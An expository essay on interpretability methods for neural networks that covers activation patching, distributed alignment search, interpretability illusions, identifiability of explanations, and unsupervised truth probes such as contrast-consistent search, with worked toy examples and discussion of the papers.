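Activation patching replaces a component's activations with ones saved from a run on another prompt, instead of deleting them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the answer. The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activations replaced by those saved from the first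 run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda found that this choice affects where a mechanism seems to be. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping landmarks. The peak from noise had supported the idea that models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers.

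The two methods also detected different attention heads when GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name. Every head they detected had appeared in an earlier, much more detailed analysis, so neither method produced a false mechanism, but both missed important parts of the one already described. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it does not normally enter. One head that usually helps by detecting a repeated name appeared to harm performance under noise, which had largely destroyed its normal attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words rather than adding noise.

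### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. The researcher writes a simple algorithm and matches each of its intermediate variables to a part of the network. An interchange intervention then replaces that part's activations on one input, the base, with the values they take on another, the source. The researcher makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share that match:

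accuracy = replacements after which network and algorithm agree / replacements tested

If the algorithm correctly predicts the effects of all such interventions, it is a causal abstraction of the network. But *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so even a perfect score shows only that the algorithm predicts the effects of those the researcher tried.

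Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how a correct hypothesis can fail this test. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is always correct. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ carries the first input. On the base (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing h₁ with its value on the source (1, 1), which is 0.60, should make the answer "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false".

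The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. After the researcher rotates them back, the first coordinate equals x₁, and replacing it gives exactly the activations for (1, 1). The sum is then 1.88 and the answer is "true". The network carried the two inputs separately, along different axes from the ones the researcher had tried.

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations automatically. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts a rotation until replacing the chosen coordinates changes the output as the hypothesized algorithm predicts. The search's target outputs therefore come from the researcher's hypothesis, which raises the question of whether the search could make any hypothesis fit.

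Geiger and colleagues found that a search over rotations of a network's activations could not easily align the network with an arbitrary algorithm. They trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. An algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair reached 100 percent accuracy. One that stores only the identity of the first object stayed near chance, at about 50 percent, although it would also solve the task. In untrained networks, the search stayed at chance when the network was small but rose above it when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Restricting the search to rotations also matters, because under certain assumptions a flexible enough nonlinear function can align any algorithm with any network.

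A researcher can name the wrong concept even when the score is perfect. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the matching coordinates almost perfectly into two parts, each carrying the identity of one word, so the model had stored the two words at this point rather than the relation between them. They could not split the equality variable this way in the network that compared pairs of objects.

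### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a search for directions can produce an interpretability illusion, an explanation that passes the usual checks but does not describe the computation. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values and then into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

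y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the input reaches it only through h₃. A probe could read the input from h₁, but the output does not depend on h₁. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the activations h only along v, so that they match the source's activations h′ in that direction:

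patched h = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

A base input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives h′ = (5, 0, 5). A patch that really replaces the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction | Patched activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

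The last patch works although h₃ still holds the original input. The two inputs give different values of h₁, and the patch adds half of that difference to h₂, which affects the output. For any base x and source x′, the patched activations are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. A search based only on the output cannot distinguish this direction from h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They gave the model incomplete sentences that named two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeated one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model had to supply the other name, here "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and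 colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction carrying the order of the names, both in that MLP and in the residual stream after it. They scored a patch at 0 percent if it did not affect the model's preference between the names, and above 100 percent if it made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
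| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The unused part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP's output step turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Most of the patch's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction lying in those dimensions. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the name-copying heads made little difference.

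A search also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. Searching can therefore produce this kind of effect in a layer that has learned nothing, which is strong evidence that the original effect is an artifact.

In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along certain directions made the model complete a fact wrongly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the unused part of these directions or patching the whole MLP again eliminated the effect. Editing a fact by changing a layer's weights can also work through a dormant pathway, so a successful edit does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

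### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They largely reproduced the measurements for the name task but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test of removing the unused part would also reject h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine. Removing the unused part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). In the example with inputs 1 and 5, patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which removes 80 percent of the effect.

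The loss is this large only because the vector's length was not restored. If we stretch the vector back to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the activations become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The same happens with the disputed direction, because what remains of it points the same way as what remains of h₃. Without stretching, the disputed direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. Either way, Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot single out h₃ in this network.

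They also doubted the evidence from language models. The patch in the MLP changed only 4.2 percent of answers, compared with 74.8 percent in the residual stream, which they saw as a failure to find any relevant structure. A preference score can reach 50 percent without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiment on facts, the search had trained on one pair of facts, so it could succeed by learning to return the source's answer, whatever the question. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the preference halfway is important, and they had also tested the name directions on new names and sentences.

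The dispute is about whether a network has natural parts that researchers should keep separate when explaining it. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the toy network's axes can make the disputed direction play the role of h₃. They also accept that the real MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and that the patch might disturb only one of them. Wu and colleagues regard such facts as discoveries about how networks distribute information. Makelov and colleagues find this cancellation unlikely, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a network would contain such a pair. They prefer explanations that keep MLPs and attention heads separate, since the two tend to do different jobs, but they acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation.

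Both sides can agree that the patch shifts the model's preference. But the results of patching the whole MLP and of using random weights make it much harder to defend the claim that this MLP passes the order of the names to later layers when the model runs unpatched.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Christopher Potts, who signed the reply, later co-wrote *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which studies a more general form of the problem. The paper points out that even copying values from real inputs can produce activations that no real input would. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The paper also reports that three common methods, including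 a version of distributed alignment search, moved activations measurably away from their natural range.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If the difference has no effect on later layers, it cannot affect a conclusion about the output. But Grant and colleagues built a small network in which a patch changed an example's class as intended by activating a hidden unit that was inactive on every natural input. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produced the intended class in one context and an unrelated class in another. A researcher who tested only the first context would have confirmed a hypothesis about a pathway the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

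### Networks that compensate

Interventions can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer also removes any output that later layers would have used.

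Later layers partly made up for the loss. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, and some later MLPs that normally lowered the score lowered it less. A small effect after ablation therefore doesn't show that a component did little in the intact network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as overdetermination, where several pathways would each be enough to produce the same behavior. This compensation can't explain why BERT did so well without information about phrase starts, because that information was deleted in the last layer.

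### From tested inputs to new ones

Even a real effect may not extend beyond the inputs on which a researcher found it. Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which changing activations along an accurate probe's direction did not reliably change behavior. The work they cite also found that circuits, sets of components thought to perform a task together, failed on different kinds of input.

Activations outside the natural range may be part of the reason. Grant and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on one group of artificial classes and tested the result on another. Interventions that moved activations further from their natural range were less accurate on the new classes, and this distance accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. Training the search to keep activations close to natural ones improved the results, although the networks in this test were very simple.

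More encouraging evidence comes from a real language model. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) developed a procedure for grouping features of Gemma-2-2B by concept, using prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To test the groups, they suppressed the features labeled for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the answer changed to the second state's capital. They then applied the procedure unchanged to three other subjects.

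| Subject | Labeled features | Random features | Most influential features, ignoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These success rates are generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair, adjusted the strength of the intervention, and counted the best result. They did the same for the random features, so the large gaps are good evidence that the labels identify features that affect the answer. The procedure can work on new subjects, though with very uneven success. But they labeled features afresh for each subject, so the results don't show that a fixed set of features keeps its meaning from one subject to another.

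## Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

Two different algorithms might both correctly predict the effect of every intervention that researchers have tried on a network. Which one the network runs is then not identifiable, because the evidence allows both answers and the difference between them matters. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help, just as watching someone's choices for longer may not reveal which of several possible rewards they are pursuing. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the evidence cannot separate.

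### Questions, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes identifiability precise by asking researchers to state three things: which questions an explanation should answer about the network, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure error. One question might be what the network would output if we set a certain neuron to zero. The error of an explanation e is

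L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the candidates has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the axes. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits this scheme, since it equals 1 − L when every question is an interchange intervention.

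In the paper's example, two parts of a network, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the network outputs A OR B, which is 1 if either part is 1. The candidate explanations are circuits, meaning sets of parts that supposedly produce the output. To get a circuit's output, the researcher holds every part outside the circuit at 0. Forcing a value on an outside part doesn't change the circuit's output, because that part has no role in the explanation.

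| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three circuits match the network perfectly. Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here two are tied for smallest, A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so a further criterion can single one out only if it treats A and B differently.

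Interventions do show which circuit is correct. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with B only, and forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with A only. That leaves the circuit with both parts, which the preference for small circuits would have discarded. Switching parts off one at a time would also have misled us. The output stays the same when either A or B is switched off alone, so someone might conclude that neither part matters. The Hydra effect creates the same difficulty in language models.

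### Why more questions help

Adding questions to a list can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it, because any explanation that answers every question on the longer list correctly also answers every question on the original list correctly.

This guarantee requires at least one candidate to be perfect, which is rarely true for a large network. Suppose one explanation has an error of 0.1 on a question and another has an error of 0.2, so the first is better. If we add a second question on which the first has an error of 0.2 and the second has an error of 0.1, both average 0.15 and are tied.

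Researchers can also reach a single answer by considering fewer explanations, as they do when they limit a probe's complexity. This is often reasonable, but someone who considers only one candidate will always find a unique best explanation, whatever the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows such restrictions but asks researchers to report them, so that readers can treat them as assumptions rather than findings.

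If several explanations survive, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. With only the ordinary inputs in our example, we couldn't say whether the network relies on A, on B or on both, but every surviving circuit contains at least one of them. This is a fact about the network because it doesn't depend on which surviving circuit we choose.

For some methods, researchers can prove in advance that the answer will be unique. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under the method's assumptions, it must recover the concepts that vary between the texts, though not their order or scale. But it cannot separate concepts that always change together in the data.

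### Trying every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether common standards in interpretability lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had only 18 connections, so there were about 262,000 ways to keep some and remove the rest.

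The researchers followed the two main strategies in the field. The first is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior and then work out what its neurons mean. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry its variables. Neither strategy picked out a single explanation. With the first, many different circuits computed XOR without error, and the neurons of a single circuit could be read as logic gates in several ways. With the second, the researchers tried only two algorithms, but both achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, and each fitted the network in more than one place.

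A simple network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. It computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), then outputs h₁ − 2h₂.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher reads h₁ as "at least one input is 1", counting the values 1 and 2 as yes. On this reading, h₂ means "both inputs are 1", and the output means "at least one but not both". Another researcher counts only the value 1 as yes, so h₁ means "exactly one input is 1", which is already the answer, and the output copies it. Both readings are right for all four possible inputs, but the first places the final step of the calculation after h₁, and the second places it at h₁ or before.

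An interchange intervention can distinguish these two readings. If both inputs are 1 and we replace h₁ with the value it takes when only one input is 1, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which we can count as 0 because it is below one half. The first reading predicts 0 and the second predicts 1, so the second is wrong. But the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested both passed every intervention of this kind. The test scores one hypothesis at a time, so two incompatible hypotheses can both get perfect scores.

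Two explanations can differ and both be correct, as when a chemist and a cook explain why bread rises. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behavior to explain and the form of the explanation, so the surviving explanations disagreed about which steps the network performs or where it performs them. They leave open whether this disagreement is a problem. People who want only to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation, but those who want to know how it works need stricter standards or several kinds of evidence that agree.

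It is unclear how far the result extends to large language models. A larger network has many more parts from which to build rival explanations, but it also does many more things, and each behavior gives researchers another chance to rule out a rival. Researchers can't check every candidate in a network of that size, so when they find one good explanation, they usually don't know how many others exist.

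### A theorem about unrestricted mappings

Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for each network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved the much stronger result that any network solving a task implements every algorithm for that task, if we place no limit on how an algorithm's variables may correspond to the network's activations.

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a layer's activations. The theorem allows any reversible function. It rests on five assumptions.

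| Assumption | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|
| We could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended | This is true of texts and digital images |
| Every layer keeps different inputs distinct | For transformers with random weights this is almost certain, if we ignore rounding |
| At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible answer | Language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice |
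| The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and a spare neuron in every layer | Modern networks are very large |
| The network solves the task | People seldom ask how a network does something that it cannot do |

The proof builds a table of answers into the mapping. Suppose the mapping turns a layer's activations into two coordinates and reserves the first for one of the algorithm's variables. Because there are far more real numbers than items on any list, each coordinate can hold a complete code for the input. The second input on the list might become (0.2, 0.2) and the third (0.3, 0.3). The first coordinate alone then identifies the input, and therefore the value of the algorithm's variable.

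An interchange intervention that takes the variable from the third input and everything else from the second produces the pair (0.3, 0.2). No real input gives this pair, so whoever designs the mapping can choose which activations it stands for. The designer can identify both inputs from the pair, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and assign the pair to activations that make the network give the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are always enough for every such pair because a tiny change to the activations doesn't change the answer.

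With such a mapping, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every interchange intervention, but we learn nothing about how the network solves the task, because the designer used the algorithm to build the mapping. The flexible readout that replays a whole game of Othello from a trace of the moves has a similar problem.

### Perfect scores on random networks

A mapping can exist even if no one can find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as flexible mappings and tested them on new examples. They began with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of objects are alike.

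When the mappings were rotations, the algorithm that compares the objects within each pair fitted the early layers of a trained network well and the third layer much worse, which could suggest that the comparisons take place early on. With the flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons take place. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible mapping scored over 80 percent on a question with two possible answers.

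The second task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, as in the earlier example of Mary and John. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, and an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. The flexible mappings reached 100 percent on copies of the models with random weights. This result goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover those networks because they cannot do the task.

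The proof describes an extreme form of overfitting, in which a mapping memorizes the right answer for every combination of inputs. The trained mappings also succeeded on new sentences, where a memorized mapping might be expected to fail, and Sutter and colleagues say it would be interesting to find out why. Those new sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names in one of their experiments, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random network. On the trained network, the flexible mapping remained perfect and a rotation still did reasonably well. The mapping for the random network had probably learned to handle particular names, which remain recognizable after passing through random layers, whereas the trained network encodes the order of the names in a way that carries over to new ones.

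The flexible mappings failed with the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object. By the theorem, some mapping aligns this algorithm with the trained network, but the scores stayed near 50 percent. A mapping could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations, so the information was still there. But the network had moved inputs closer together when they gave the same results for both comparisons. In the third layer, the closest inputs with different results were about 45 times as far apart as the closest inputs with the same results, compared with about twice as far apart in the raw input. A mapping that recovers exactly which object came first therefore has to rely on very fine differences. The difficulty of learning a mapping can be evidence about the network, even when a perfect mapping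 is certain to exist.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers who use interventions still face the old question of how complex a probe may be. Allowing only rotations misses anything that a network encodes in a more complicated way, but allowing any mapping lets researchers find whatever they look for. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, the scores for rotations rose roughly with its performance, while the most flexible mappings scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes rotations look like the better guide, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even rotations may partly learn the task.

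### The rock and the traffic light

Philosophers had a similar dispute about when ordinary objects run programs. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if we can pair the system's states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that accounts of this kind are trivial, because almost anything would then run almost any program. For example, a program might change a traffic light from red to green to amber and back to red. If a rock warms in the sun from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13, we can pair 10 and 13 degrees with red, 11 with green and 12 with amber, and the rock then counts as running the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the new theorem to these arguments.

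David Chalmers answered in 1996 that a program's state has several parts. To run the program, a physical system must have matching parts that affect one another in matching ways, including in situations that never arise. Suppose the traffic light has a button that turns it red early. Some part of the rock would have to correspond to the button, and changing that part at 11 degrees would have to put the rock into the state that we paired with red. Our pairing specifies no such part or effect.

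The theorem is troubling because interchange interventions test for exactly this kind of causal match. Geiger and colleagues see it as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, since its mappings get the effects of interventions right.

### Which translations to allow

Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed translations. A translation describes the system in new variables without losing information, as rotating a pair of axes does. The system implements the algorithm if, after some allowed translation, we can group the new variables, ignore the finer details, and get the algorithm with the effects of interventions preserved. This is causal abstraction with the added requirement that we specify which translations are allowed.

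We can sometimes work out a result that a circuit never computes. Suppose two circuits each decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. The second also checks the left pair, but then computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, without checking the right pair separately. We can still work out whether the right pair matches from the second circuit's other two results. If the left pair matches and the final answer is "alike", the right pair must match too. With +1 for yes and −1 for no, the missing result is the product of the other two, just as the color of an Othello disc is the product of its ownership (whether it belongs to the player about to move) and the turn (which color moves next).

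If we allow a translation based on this rule, the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm. The translation is rather unnatural, because to set the result for the left pair to "no match", we would have to fix one variable of the second circuit and rewrite the rule for another, so that the final answer depended only on the right pair. Many people would deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm.

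Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that it does, because the translation would let us control the second circuit as if it were the first. For the same reason, they are willing to accept that every network implements every algorithm for its task, in a minimal sense. But they deny that all these true claims explain anything. A good explanation should also let us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried and after further training.

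Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If our explanation is that the child checks each pair and compares the results, the child should also manage pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. If they can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models. In 2025 Huang and others used linear translations to locate an algorithm's variables inside a model, which helped predict whether the model would solve new versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead.

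This could justify preferring linear translations where they predict well, but not as a general rule. Geiger and colleagues point to small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the activation along that direction. A search that allowed only linear translations would miss this code. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limits on translations to vary with the kind of system and task.

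They also describe the theorem's mappings as very hard to learn, which would make the threat mostly theoretical. The experiments support this only in part. The algorithm that stores the first object was hard to align, but other mappings were learned easily enough to align random networks with algorithms those networks do not run in any useful sense.

A related difficulty arises when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects match, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as matching. We would naturally say that it misrepresents this pair, but we could also describe it with a slightly different algorithm that has the exception built in. That algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the network makes no error. To call the case a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues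 suggest that simpler algorithms may predict more, or that a larger system may treat the output as an error and correct it.

Their account accepts the theorem, but the analyst still has to decide which translations to allow and which new cases belong to the same task. A researcher who counted only sentences with familiar names as part of the task would have found that the random Pythia network implements the algorithm, while one who included new names would have found that it does not. Neither could have known the result in advance, because it depended on the network. An unrestricted mapping, by contrast, gives the same answer for every network that meets the theorem's assumptions. Testing predictions on new cases can therefore show that an explanation is wrong, although two different algorithms could still pass every such test that anyone thinks to run.

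## Beliefs: the search for a truth direction

When researchers say that a language model believes something, rival explanations are again hard to rule out, because many other properties correlate with truth. True sentences tend to be widely accepted, easy to check and full of words that often occur together. A direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones might encode any of these properties instead. Even a direction that encoded truth would not be a belief unless the model used it.

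### From information to belief

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between carrying information and representing. Two things carry information about each other if they reliably vary together, which is roughly what a probe measures. A state represents something only if it plays a role in the system that depends on what the state is about. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent it, because the tree doesn't use that information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a representation can also be false, as when a map shows a bridge that no longer exists, while information is always true.

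In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into three criteria for language networks, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares with its own. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The altered Othello boards illustrate the last criterion. After researchers changed an encoded disc, the network misrepresented the game it had been given and made wrong predictions as a result.

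Harding wanted representation to explain a network's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* drops Harding's third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible, because neither explains success or failure alone. For example, a network could represent the board correctly and still fail to work out the legal moves. But the criterion is hard to give up for beliefs, since a state that could never be false would be a strange sort of belief.

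*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for belief. Economists can measure what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can instead look inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine its output.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of a failure |
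|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Paris is in France" comes out false |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rephrasing | "The cup is to the right of the dog" comes out true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" false |
| Uniformity | The same readout works for every subject | The direction has to be reversed for sentences about numbers |
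| Use | The output depends on the state | Changing the state makes no difference to what the model writes |

A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy has the same role here as charity does in interpreting a foreign language, where we first assume that speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leave their views on harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the true answer is usually also the accepted one, so the requirement cannot separate truth from general agreement.

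Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, and as a result we keep track of the truth about some things.

### Searching by logical shape

A probe trained on labeled sentences can learn only from answers that people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that has the logical properties of truth.

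The researcher starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes two texts for each, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". One difference between the model's activations for the two texts comes from their last words. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes, the method then implicitly assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is the one between true and false.

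A linear probe turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

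CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent accuracy, while CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This result made the method exciting because it suggested that a probe could recover what a model knew when its answers were wrong. However, it came from a single model, because most of the others were not misled.

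The loss also does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, so they did use the correct answers at this step.

Kaarel Hänni compares the approach to Ramsification, a way of defining new terms by the roles they play in a theory. If a theory contains the claims that electrons have charge and that they cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever makes those claims most nearly true. Here the theory contains only the claims that a sentence and its negation have opposite truth values and that each value is definite. Hänni expected some convoluted meanings to fit such a theory too, but hoped to exclude them by searching only among features a model had learned.

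### Other properties with the same shape

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of dividing the questions into two groups satisfies the theory perfectly. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe that gives h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has zero loss, because the two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, even though h depends only on the number of letters in the question.

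A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any trained probe and any division of the questions, we can construct a new probe by replacing each probability p with 1 − p wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with the division. The new probe follows the division exactly and has the same loss as the original, provided we first adjust the loss slightly to treat "Yes" and "No" alike.

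The theorems don't show whether a linear probe could express such a division or whether training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS and two other label-free methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of all three methods at judging the reviews fell to chance. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by the random word. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, did the same, some of them perfectly.

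A real dataset is unlikely to contain anything so odd, but the next test was more natural. The prompt now included Alice's opinion of the review, positive or negative, again chosen at random, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than Alice's opinion itself.

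In a third test, the prompt showed Alice answering example questions about the topic of a text, but didn't state her opinion on the question being tested. Her answers were correct except when the topic was a company, where she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for all other topics. The other two methods mostly predicted the right answer.

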